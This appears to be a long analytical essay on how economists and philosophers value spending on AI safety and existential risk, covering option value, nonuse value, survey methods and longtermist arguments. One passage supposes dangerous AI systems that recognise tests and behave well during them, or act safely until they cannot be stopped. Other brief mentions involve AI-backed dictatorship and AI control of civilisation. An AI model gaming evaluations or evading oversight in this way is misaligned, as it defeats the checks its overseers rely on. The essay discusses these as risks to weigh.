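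Fisher and Hanemann argued that if people can learn about an irreversible project only by starting it, the case for doing some of it now becomes stronger. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies under the seabed. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Laboratory tests of AI systems are more like the plant research, but some dangers may arise only when millions of people use a system, or when many systems interact.

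Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. Expanding a technology reveals its effects but can't be undone, while waiting delays the gains. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company may scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with its current information. In their model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to expand, so society can only benefit if the company chooses to stay below the cap. The cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case without requiring the regulator to know what the company knows. They also show that it is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

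Their argument supports paying for regulators' expertise as well as research. A speed limit that responds to evidence is little better than a fixed one if nobody in government can interpret the evidence. In their model, time also allows people to develop safeguards that make a dangerous technology safe.

### Survival and the choices of later people

Philosophers extend the idea of keeping options open to human survival. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh says economists might call Toby Ord's concern for humanity's long-term potential "the option value of species survival". Leigh pairs it with the philosopher William MacAskill's view that our descendants will probably have wiser values than we do. On this view, people who are unsure what a good future looks like still have reason to prevent extinction, because survivors could work out the answer and act on it.

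The argument is attractive because extinction, unlike a bad way of living, leaves nobody to correct the mistake. But people who pay for human survival leave the decision to others, so the option has value only if those others would choose well. Someone who buys an option on a park visit, by contrast, will decide for herself whether to go.

Suppose later generations must choose between a future worth 100 and one worth −100, and extinction is worth 0. If they have an 80% chance of choosing well, the choice is worth 60. At 50% it is worth nothing, and at 40% it is worth −20. Survival is worthwhile in this example as long as they do better than chance. They need to be much more reliable if the worst futures are far worse than the best are good. If the bad future were worth −500, they would have to choose well more than 83% of the time.

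Leigh reports an argument by O'Brien that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, so the total wellbeing of animals on Earth could already be negative. If so, human survival might matter to animals mainly because people could one day reduce that suffering. That possibility benefits animals only if people act on it, and people could also add to their suffering.

Option value also depends on later people still being free to choose. Leigh warns that a government or company with sufficiently advanced AI could gain so much power that ordinary competition and political correction would stop working. Billions of people might survive but have no say in the world's future. In the example, if later generations had only a 50% chance of being free to choose, and the two futures were equally likely if they weren't, the value of 60 would fall to 30. So a funder who wants to preserve humanity's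 choices should care about concentrated power as well as extinction.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep options open, because technology often changes faster than the law. But public money spent on the technical and legal means to stop a dangerous deployment buys an option with no value if officials would never use them.

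An analyst also should not count the benefit of future choices twice. If her estimate of the value of survival assumes that later people will learn and improve, it already includes the value of their being able to choose.

### When waiting doesn't help

All these arguments for delay assume that warning comes before disaster, which may not be true of AI. If a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it, years of safe operation are weak evidence that it is harmless, and becoming more confident over time, as happens in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, would be a mistake. A test may also miss the systems that matter most. Suppose the test in the earlier example catches only 10% of dangerous systems, because the rest can recognise a test and behave well during it. The test is then worth nothing to a developer who understands this weakness. A developer who thinks the test is perfect and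 deploys whatever passes gets 81 − 90 = −9 on average, which is worse than having no test and never deploying. A funder should therefore pay for evidence of how much a test misses as well as for the test itself.

Delay can also close off options. People who die while waiting for a treatment can't benefit from it later, and a pandemic might strike before AI could help stop it. A rival might deploy first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another company will release the same dangerous system, untested, before the results arrive. The test can help only in the other half of cases, so its value falls from 81 to 40.5.

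Waiting to spend on safety can also have value. The OECD observes that costs can be as irreversible as benefits, as when someone buys equipment with only one use. A government that built an expensive laboratory to test today's AI systems might find it useless for testing the next kind. This risk favours starting with cheap, adaptable projects, but it isn't a good reason to delay all safety research, because that research produces much of what a funder would be waiting to learn.

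Most safety spending only slightly raises the chance that a choice will remain open. Reiling and Anderson point out that people pay less for an option if they doubt that the good will be there when they want it. A programme that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 1.0% to 0.9% raises the chance of still having the choice from 99.0% to 99.1%. If the choice is worth 81, as it is with the perfect test, that increase is worth 0.081.

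## Nonuse value: paying for a future one will not see

Someone who is certain she will never visit a canyon has no use for an option to visit it, but she might still pay to stop a power company from flooding it. Until the 1960s, economists generally left this willingness to pay out of their calculations. In 1958, John Krutilla co-wrote a leading study of rival plans to dam Hells Canyon, in the north-western United States. According to Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, Krutilla and his co-author compared the plans on electricity, flood control and navigation, and treated the wilderness's beauty as separate from economic efficiency.

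In a 1967 article, Krutilla argued that the survival of a great landscape or a fragile ecosystem is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". He meant people who feel poorer when a species dies out, even one they would never have seen. If a dam destroys such a place, their loss belongs among the dam's costs. Banzhaf contrasts this with the view of the ecologist Aldo Leopold, whom Krutilla admired. Leopold complained that when songbirds seemed to be disappearing, their defenders had to claim that insects would overrun everyone without them, because only economic arguments counted. On Krutilla's view, people's love of songbirds was itself an economic reason to keep them.

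Nonuse value is what people would pay for something they will never use. It consists of existence value, which is what they would pay simply for the thing to exist, and bequest value, which is what they would pay so that later people can have it. A report from the National Academies credits Krutilla with introducing both. Suppose a woman who will never visit Hells Canyon would pay $20 to keep it wild, $12 of it for her grandchildren's sake. Her bequest value is $12, and the remaining $8 is her existence value.

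Dana (2019), in *Existence Value and Federal Preservation Regulation*, argues that destroying a natural resource harms people in other states who value its existence, and that this harm is an externality, like drifting smoke. Regulation that prevents such harm can therefore make society better off, as regulating smoke can. If so, a company that endangers humanity's future also harms living people who care about that future, whether or not they expect to see it.

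### How nonuse value entered American law

America's Superfund law lets governments recover money from polluters for damage to natural resources. In the 1980s the Interior Department told officials to value a resource at its market price whenever it had one. Ten states, three environmental organisations and some businesses challenged the department's rules in court, according to *Natural Resource Damages*.

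A federal appeals court decided *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* in July 1989. The judges imagined a spill that killed a colony of fur seals. Under the department's rules, the polluter would owe the price of the pelts, about $15 each. ELR's *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989) reports that the court rejected this reliance on market prices because a resource sold in a competitive market can still be worth more than its price. The court also struck down a rule that limited damages to the value of lost use whenever that was less than the cost of restoring the resource. It let the department keep using surveys that ask people what they would pay.

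Richard Carson and colleagues, who worked on such surveys, concluded from the ruling that polluters could owe money for lost nonuse value and that the department had no good reason to rank surveys below every other method. But the judges also approved a discount rate of 10% a year, at which $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as 85 cents. At that rate, people's concern for the distant future could be included in damages but would add very little to them.

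### Caring about survival after one's own death

The value of a statistical life covers only a person's own risk of death. A woman of 85 gains almost no safety from a programme that prevents an AI catastrophe forty years from now, so she would pay close to nothing for it to protect herself. Yet she may care a great deal whether her grandchildren live out their lives and whether humanity, whoever its members turn out to be, continues into the next century. The first concern is a bequest value, and the second is closer to an existence value.

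The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that people care deeply about what happens after they die. He asks how they would react if they knew that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their deaths. They would live as long as before, but he thinks many would lose interest in what they were doing. There would be little point, for example, in looking for a cure for cancer that was decades away. If he is right, people have a stake in humanity's survival that a measure of their own risk of death leaves out.

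The comparison with wilderness is imperfect because people who loved a canyon are still alive to mourn it after it floods, while extinction leaves no one to mourn, so it is less obvious who suffers the loss of existence value. Shulman and Thornley discuss the general problem of how a compromised moral commitment makes a person worse off. On one theory of wellbeing, a person is worse off whenever something she wants fails to happen, so extinction after her death could harm her if wellbeing can depend on events after death. On other theories, her experiences matter too, including the unpleasant experience of thinking about the danger while she is alive.

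If the benefit is peace of mind, as the second answer holds, a government could provide it by convincing people that AI is safe, without making AI any safer. A programme that halved the risk in secret would provide none of it. Anyone who thinks the secret programme is better must either accept that people can have a stake in events they never experience or rely on the interests of future people.

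### Moral commitments in a cost-benefit test

Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that officials should count such concerns. American agencies have established methods for valuing risks to health and safety, but they struggle with rules meant to protect moral values, and sometimes ignore those values. Posner and Sunstein reason that people are worse off when others violate their moral commitments, and that a cost-benefit test is supposed to include whatever makes people worse off. They say the best measure of the loss is what people would pay to prevent it. They apply this reasoning to protecting foreigners, children, animals and future generations, among others.

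Posner and Sunstein accept that the law forbids agencies to count some commitments, and that sparing the feelings of people who hold moral values is not the main reason to protect those values. A rule against cruelty to animals, for example, exists mainly for the animals' sake. They claim only that the losses to people who care are real and might be large.

Shulman and Thornley describe two precedents. The Justice Department justified a rule on access to public buildings partly by what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If each of them would pay even a few pennies, the benefits would exceed the costs. The department also used an estimate of what Americans would pay to prevent rape when it wrote a rule to reduce rape in prisons.

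Posner and Sunstein go further and suggest that an agency that ignores moral commitments may be acting arbitrarily, which would allow a court to strike down its rule. They rely partly on the *Ohio* case. Applying it to an agency deciding how much to spend on a future danger seems a stretch, because the judges were interpreting particular pollution laws that made companies pay for damage already done.

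An agency that counts moral commitments also has to count those it finds inconvenient. Some people believe that slowing AI down would be wrong because it would delay cures for the sick, and they might pay to prevent a slowdown. A few think the world would be better without humans. The bias towards the rich also applies to moral commitments. A billionaire who would pay $10 million to protect the distant future counts a million times as much as an equally sincere nurse who would pay $10.

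### Five dollars each for refuges

Shulman and Thornley use the term "altruistic willingness to pay" for the amount people would pay to honour a moral commitment. They apply it to "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges, whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe.

If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for such goods, the total would be $1.65 billion a year ($5 × 330 million people). Shulman and Thornley think this would build extensive refuges, and it is more than the $1 billion a year they allow for AI safety and governance. But the $5 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual amount. At 50 cents each, the total would be $165 million a year.

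An average can also hide disagreement. If a tenth of Americans would pay $50 and everyone else nothing, the average is $5, so a programme that taxed everyone $4 would pass the test. Nine in ten people would then be paying for something they did not want, and unlike AI safety research, it would hardly lower their own risk of death.

Shulman and Thornley argue against the view that governments should leave moral causes to charities. They say a citizen may be willing to contribute only if many others do too, which a tax, unlike a charity, can guarantee.

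Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to increase altruistic willingness to pay by persuading people, as environmentalists have done over six decades. Some evidence suggests that people's views on AI can shift quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book event before and after Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. But the audience had chosen to come, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. If an hour's discussion can alter a person's valuation, analysts have to decide whether to measure that valuation before or after the discussion, and AI companies could also hold events to influence it.

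### The double-counting objection

Economists have a standard objection to adding altruistic values to a cost-benefit test. Suppose a project is worth £100 to Ben but costs him £120 in tax. Ann cares about Ben and values each £1 he gains at 30p. If an analyst adds the value Ann places on Ben's benefit, the total is £100 + £30 − £120 = £10, so the project passes. But the project leaves Ben £20 worse off, so Ann would be sorry to see it go ahead.

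The analyst has counted Ann's concern about what Ben receives but not about what he pays. If *B* is Ben's benefit, *C* is his cost and *a* is how much Ann values each pound he gains, the correct total is

(B − C) + a(B − C) = (1 + a)(B − C)

With these numbers, it is 1.3 × −£20, or −£26. Ann's concern enlarges a project's net gain or loss but can never turn one into the other, so an analyst who wants to know only whether a project passes can leave her concern out.

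Shulman and Thornley accept this reasoning but deny that it applies to refuges, because future people will not pay for them. A taxpayer's concern for future people's benefit is therefore not offset by concern about their costs. If Ann would pay £30 to protect people in the next century and her share of the tax is £20, she is £10 better off.

The reply works for refuges that today's taxpayers fund. It is weaker if the government borrows the money, because later taxpayers will have to service the debt. It is also weaker for a policy that protects future people by slowing AI development, since they might inherit fewer medicines and less wealth, and Ann would have to weigh those losses against their safety.

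AI safety research also protects living people, which creates another difficulty. The double-counting objection still applies to what Ann would pay for Ben's safety, at least if she cares about his wellbeing as he sees it. If she wants him to be safe even when he would rather keep his money, the costs and benefits no longer cancel out in this way. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of Ann's payment is for herself, how much is for Ben and how much is for people not yet born, but she may never have divided it up.

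### Asking people what they would pay

A person who will never visit a canyon doesn't buy a ticket or travel there, so her behaviour reveals little about its nonuse value, and economists have to ask her. The usual method is contingent valuation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a way to estimate the nonuse value of public goods by survey. Researchers describe a programme and how people would pay for it, often through a tax. They then ask each person whether she would vote for it at a stated price, and vary the price between people.

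The cost-benefit test uses average willingness to pay, while a majority vote depends on the median. Suppose 80% of people would vote for a program that cost them $10 each, 50% would at $30 and 20% would at $100. The median is then $30. The average is at least $32, because 30% of people would pay at least $10 but not $30, another 30% would pay at least $30 but not $100, and 20% would pay at least $100.

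The method became famous after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska's Prince William Sound in 1989. Most Americans had never been there. *Environmental & Recreational (Non-Market) Values* reports that researchers used a large survey to estimate that the spill had cost the country about $2.8 billion in lost nonuse value. Carson's team, which carried out the survey for the state of Alaska, asked people about a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. The median household would pay about $31 for it.

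Exxon had an obvious interest in challenging such figures, and it paid for research into the method. In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were:

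| Birds saved each year | Average payment | Payment per thousand birds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $40 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $3.90 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $0.44 |

Stated willingness to pay hardly changed although the number of birds rose a hundredfold, a pattern called scope insensitivity. An analyst using the first group's answers would get a value per bird about ninety times higher than an analyst using the third group's.

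In 1992 Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked one group of people in Vancouver what they would pay for better environmental services in general, then how much of that should go to preparing for disasters, and then how much of the disaster money should go to rescue equipment and staff. They asked another group only about rescue equipment and staff. The first group allotted an average of about $14 to rescue, while people in the second group said they would pay about $120. Kahneman and Knetsch also had other people rate how much moral satisfaction they would get from giving to various causes, and these ratings predicted fairly well which causes attracted the largest stated payments. They concluded that people were stating what they would pay for the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, rather than the value of the cause itself.

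Moral satisfaction is a benefit too, as a defender of altruistic willingness to pay could point out, but people could get the same satisfaction from contributing to many other causes. It also doesn't depend on whether the programme works. Someone who feels she has done her part for the future by paying $5 feels the same whether the refuge would save civilisation or fail.

### When the good is a smaller probability

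For AI safety, the most damaging evidence concerns how people value changes in probability. In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed earlier surveys about health risks and carried out new ones. They found that the amount people said they would pay usually rose much less than proportionally with the reduction in risk.

People could have good reasons to value the first 2,000 birds more than the next 2,000, since a few may be enough to keep a species going, but this reasoning doesn't apply to small probabilities. Cutting a risk by 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times as likely to prevent the harm as cutting it by 1 in 100,000. Someone who would pay $1 for the smaller cut should therefore pay close to $100 for the larger one, as long as $100 is a small part of her income.

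Suppose a survey finds that Americans would pay an average of $60 to cut the risk of extinction after their own deaths by 1 in 1,000, and $50 to cut it by 1 in 100,000. An official is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a programme that would cut it by 1 in 10,000. Scaling from the first answer, she would value the programme at a tenth of $60 per person, or about $2 billion for the country. Scaling from the second, she would value it at ten times $50 per person, or $165 billion. The programme costs far more than the first estimate and far less than the second. Both estimates come from the same survey, so she can't use it to work out what either cut in risk is worth.

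She could instead ask about the 1-in-10,000 cut directly. People might say they would pay $55 each, or $18 billion in total, and the programme would pass. But they would also pay $50 each for a programme a tenth as effective, so that would pass too. Nearly any cause that sounded serious would justify the same budget, whatever it achieved. The $5 per person per year for refuges in Shulman and Thornley's example has the same problem, because it doesn't depend on how much risk the refuges would remove.

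### What defenders of the surveys say

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the US oceans agency, NOAA, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to measure lost nonuse value. In 1993 the panel said a well-run survey could give a court a reasonable starting point for setting damages. It recommended interviewing people in person, asking them to vote yes or no at a stated price, and reminding them that they could spend the money on other things. It also said a survey should be considered unreliable if people's answers didn't vary enough with the size of the damage.

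Randall (1993) also defended the method as valid for assessing damages in *Passive-use values and contingent valuation*. Carson argued that the bird experiment was a poor test. The researchers recruited people in shopping malls and described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen little difference between them. Carson also reviewed other studies that asked separate groups about different amounts of a good. In most of them, people would pay significantly more for the larger amount.

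This is a good answer to the claim that such surveys measure nothing. It doesn't help much with small probabilities. A survey can pass Carson's test if people would pay $60 for the large cut in risk and $50 for the small one, provided the sample is big enough to rule out chance, but the official in the example needs answers roughly proportional to the size of the cut. The *Exxon Valdez* survey avoided this problem because respondents valued a programme that would prevent the next spill, not one that would make it slightly less likely.

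The insensitivity may come partly from how researchers present small numbers. In 2001 Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham asked people what they would pay for a safer car, and showed some of them pictures of the risk. People who saw the risk as coloured dots in a large field of dots said they would pay amounts nearly proportional to the reduction in risk. Dots might not work as well for extinction. Drivers know that car accidents happen every day, whereas people asked about extinction may doubt the stated probability and answer according to their own.

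### What the public says about extinction

Many people say they care about catastrophic AI risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% did.

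People can agree with a statement without paying anything or choosing between AI safety and something else. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. About 23% said AI would not cause extinction. These two groups would respond differently to new evidence about the risk, though both might pay nothing today.

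In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

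A method like this shows which messages people prefer, but not how strongly they feel about any of them. Someone deeply worried about extinction would still rank it last if she worried more about her children and her job. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. They were also looking for messages that would get people to sign petitions or contact politicians, and a person may avoid a frightening message but still want the government to deal with the danger.

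In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied a question closer to nonuse value, whether people think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives. They asked people to compare a world with no catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and one where it kills everyone. Shulman and Thornley report that only 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

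If the 23% reflects what people think most of the time, they are mostly concerned about the people who would die, whom the ordinary cost-benefit test already counts. Nonuse value would then add little to the budget. If the 77% is closer to what they would think on reflection, nonuse value could add a great deal. But people in that group were told to assume a very good future, and someone who expects a bad one has less reason to pay for it.

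None of these surveys asked people how much they would pay to reduce the risk. To measure that, researchers would have to describe a catastrophe that would happen only after the respondents had died, so that the answers excluded the value they place on their own safety. Researchers would also have to offer one group a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000 and another a reduction of 1 in 100,000, and check that the first group would pay roughly a hundred times as much.

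## The value of future generations

Nonuse value counts the wellbeing of future people only to the extent that living people would pay to protect it. Many philosophers object that a girl born in 2200 will care about her own life whether or not anyone in 2026 did, so her wellbeing should count for her sake. If it does, the loss from extinction includes every life that would otherwise have followed.

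In 1984 Derek Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. He himself thought that killing the last 1% made far more difference, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, and Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, all develop this thought into an argument for reducing existential risk. It has four main premises:

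1. The future may contain a vast number of people.
2. Their lives would be good on average.
3. The more good lives there are, the better, whenever they happen and whether or not the people already exist.
4. People today can change the chance that these lives happen.

### How a tiny cut in risk becomes a vast benefit

If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. He calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and conscious computer programs.

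Greaves and MacAskill apply the same method to spending on AI. They assume a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, well below the 1–10% they report from expert surveys. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would cut this chance by at least a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. Their most cautious estimate is that 100 trillion people are still to come, based on 10 billion per century for a million years. The $1 billion would then save a billion lives in expectation, or one life per dollar, compared with a cost of about $4,000 per life for malaria nets, their benchmark for doing good in the near future.

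Their preferred estimate is at least 10²⁴ future lives, which would raise the result to ten billion lives per dollar. But if the number is only 100 trillion, their calculations imply that asteroid detection and pandemic prevention both do less good per dollar than malaria nets. Without space settlement or digital people, their argument therefore depends on the AI example, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports its cost-effectiveness.

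### How many people, and how good their lives would be

Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such figures describe how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold rather than how many are likely to live. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. He cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

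Greaves and MacAskill's reasoning suggests the reply that what matters is the expected number of people, which a small chance of a very large population can dominate. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that 100 trillion people will live adds 100 billion to the expected number, more than three times the projection. The projection therefore undermines the argument only for someone who is nearly certain that the projection is right, or who refuses to let small chances of enormous populations determine the conclusion.

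The value of future generations also depends on whether their lives would be good. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people on average have lives well worth living, but a few philosophers, such as David Benatar, deny this. If those philosophers are right, saving humanity from extinction would add to total suffering.

Even so, a pessimist might fund some AI safety work. Greaves and MacAskill also worry about futures with enormous populations and bad governments. A dictator with an AI police force could crush every rebellion and then hand power to an AI system that shared his goals and never died. Preventing that would improve future lives without adding to their number.

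### Does anyone lose by never existing?

On the person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. A couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, because the child never exists. Likewise, extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but not for people who had not yet been conceived. Jan Narveson and Johann Frick have defended views of this kind, and Thorstad thinks they may succeed even if the number of possible future people is astronomical.

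Parfit identified a problem for strict person-affecting views. Suppose a government uses up natural resources and leaves people in 2200 much poorer. Its policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. The policy therefore makes none of them worse off, and such a view can't condemn it as long as their lives are worth living. It has the same trouble condemning a permanent AI-backed dictatorship on behalf of people born under it.

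John Broome found a problem with the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child whose lifetime wellbeing is 40, or the same child with a wellbeing of 80. If having no child is exactly as good as having her at either level, then the two levels must be equally good. But 80 is plainly better for her. Defenders of the idea can answer that having a child and having none can't be ranked precisely, which is different from being equally good.

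Most people also think it would be wrong to create a child who would do nothing but suffer. If her suffering counts against creating her, it isn't obvious why another child's happiness wouldn't count in favour of creating that child. A view that counts only the suffering also implies that extinction has at least one benefit, because it prevents all future bad lives.

Judging worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing also has an unwelcome implication, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so by this measure theirs is the better world.

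Someone unsure how much future lives count might give them less weight than present ones, but only a drastic reduction would matter. If a future life counts for a thousandth of a present one, 100 trillion future people still count as much as 100 billion present people, about twelve times today's population.

### Discounting welfare and discounting money

One reason to discount future money is that people will probably be richer. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023) that someone can discount money for this reason and still give every generation's welfare equal weight. Discounting welfare itself, which economists call pure time preference, is far more controversial. It counts the same year of life, with the same pleasures and pains, as less important because it comes later.

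Even a low discount rate greatly reduces the weight given to future generations. Suppose 100 million people are born every year forever. At 0.5% a year, the British Treasury's allowance for impatience, they would together count as much as 20 billion people born today (100 million ÷ 0.005). At 0.1%, they would count as much as 100 billion.

Many philosophers see no reason why people should matter less because they live later. An official in 1526 who discounted welfare at 1% a year would have considered one death that year worse than 140 deaths in 2026. Defenders of discounting reply that people do care more about those close to them in time, and that governments should respect this. That may justify favouring our grandchildren over strangers in the distant future, but it's harder to see how it justifies favouring strangers in 2500 over those in 2600.

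A less controversial reason to discount distant welfare is that humanity may not survive to enjoy it. A 20% chance of extinction each century has about the same effect as a discount rate of 0.22% a year.

### Thorstad's challenge

David Thorstad builds an objection on that uncertainty. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts for the sake of argument that all good lives count equally. He starts with a model of Ord's in which each century of human life has the same value *v* and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

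v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that spending removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and does nothing about later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which together come to *v* ÷ *r*. The benefit is therefore

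fr × (v ÷ r) = fv

The benefit of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth brings it down to 18%. That raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and since survival is worth 5*v*, the benefit is 0.1*v*. If the risk were 2%, the same proportional cut would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival would be worth 50*v*, so the benefit would again be 0.1*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only *v*, the value of one century of human life.

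If a century contains 10 billion lives, a tenth of a century is still worth a billion lives. Thorstad is arguing against the stronger claim that tiny cuts in risk are worth more than anything else a donor could fund. In this model, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth a hundredth of a life.

Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. On this model, a high risk in every century means there is less future to save, yet people who want others to worry about extinction often stress how likely it is.

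Later centuries could be worth more than this one if there are more people or they live better. Thorstad works out the value of a one-tenth cut in this century's risk when value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now (linear growth) or to its square (quadratic growth):

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
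| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Growth raises the value of reducing risk, but far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. Without growth, and at a 20% risk per century, a programme that cut the risk by a tenth in this and every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

### If the danger will soon pass

The obvious reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation passes through a dangerous period after it becomes able to destroy itself, and is fairly safe if it survives. Thorstad agrees that this "time of perils" could rescue the argument, provided that the period is short and the later risk is very low. With a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period, a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth:

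| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she may as well enjoy the time she has.

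Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so if each cared about everyone in the world as much as its own people, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk, far less than the argument needs. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 this century and the total risk at 1 in 6. Settlements may not protect people from AI, because a system able to take over the Earth could probably reach Mars.

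Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also direct one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, which is unlikely for a public good.

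Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the idea that existential risk will fall sharply after a dangerous period "probably false". The later paper more cautiously calls the arguments for it inconclusive. It also sets aside the argument most relevant here, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. Greaves and MacAskill think an AI system in control of civilisation could stay in control for as long as civilisation lasts. If so, this century could settle humanity's prospects permanently, and a donor who fears AI more than any other risk would have a reason to expect much lower risk afterwards. She would still need to explain why those in control would prevent every later danger, and why their rule would be worth preserving.

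### Risk in one century and risk over all time

Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. This assumes that the cut raises the chance of all 10¹⁶ future lives by the same amount. Thorstad argues that this confuses the risk in one period with the risk over all time. Avoiding a catastrophe this century doesn't secure all those lives, because humanity would also have to survive the ten million centuries in the next billion years.

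To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need a risk of no more than about 1 in 540,000 per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% many pessimists expect this century. A seemingly tiny cut in the risk over all time may therefore require an enormous cut in the risk in each century, including centuries that people alive today can do little about.

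The mistake of ignoring risk in later centuries greatly inflates the benefit. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and spending lowers this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point. With Bostrom's population of a billion, surviving this century adds an expected 5 billion lives, so the spending saves an expected 50 lives instead of 100 million. Bostrom's figure would be about right only if later centuries were almost perfectly safe.

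### Other benefits that could last as long

Parfit expected the survivors of a terrible war to repopulate the Earth eventually. Alexandrie and Eden show that this depends on what determines how many children people have. In Thomas Malthus's model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, incomes rise, and people have more children until the population recovers. But if social norms determine family size, survivors keep having the usual number of children, and a population that has fallen by half remains half the size it would otherwise have been.

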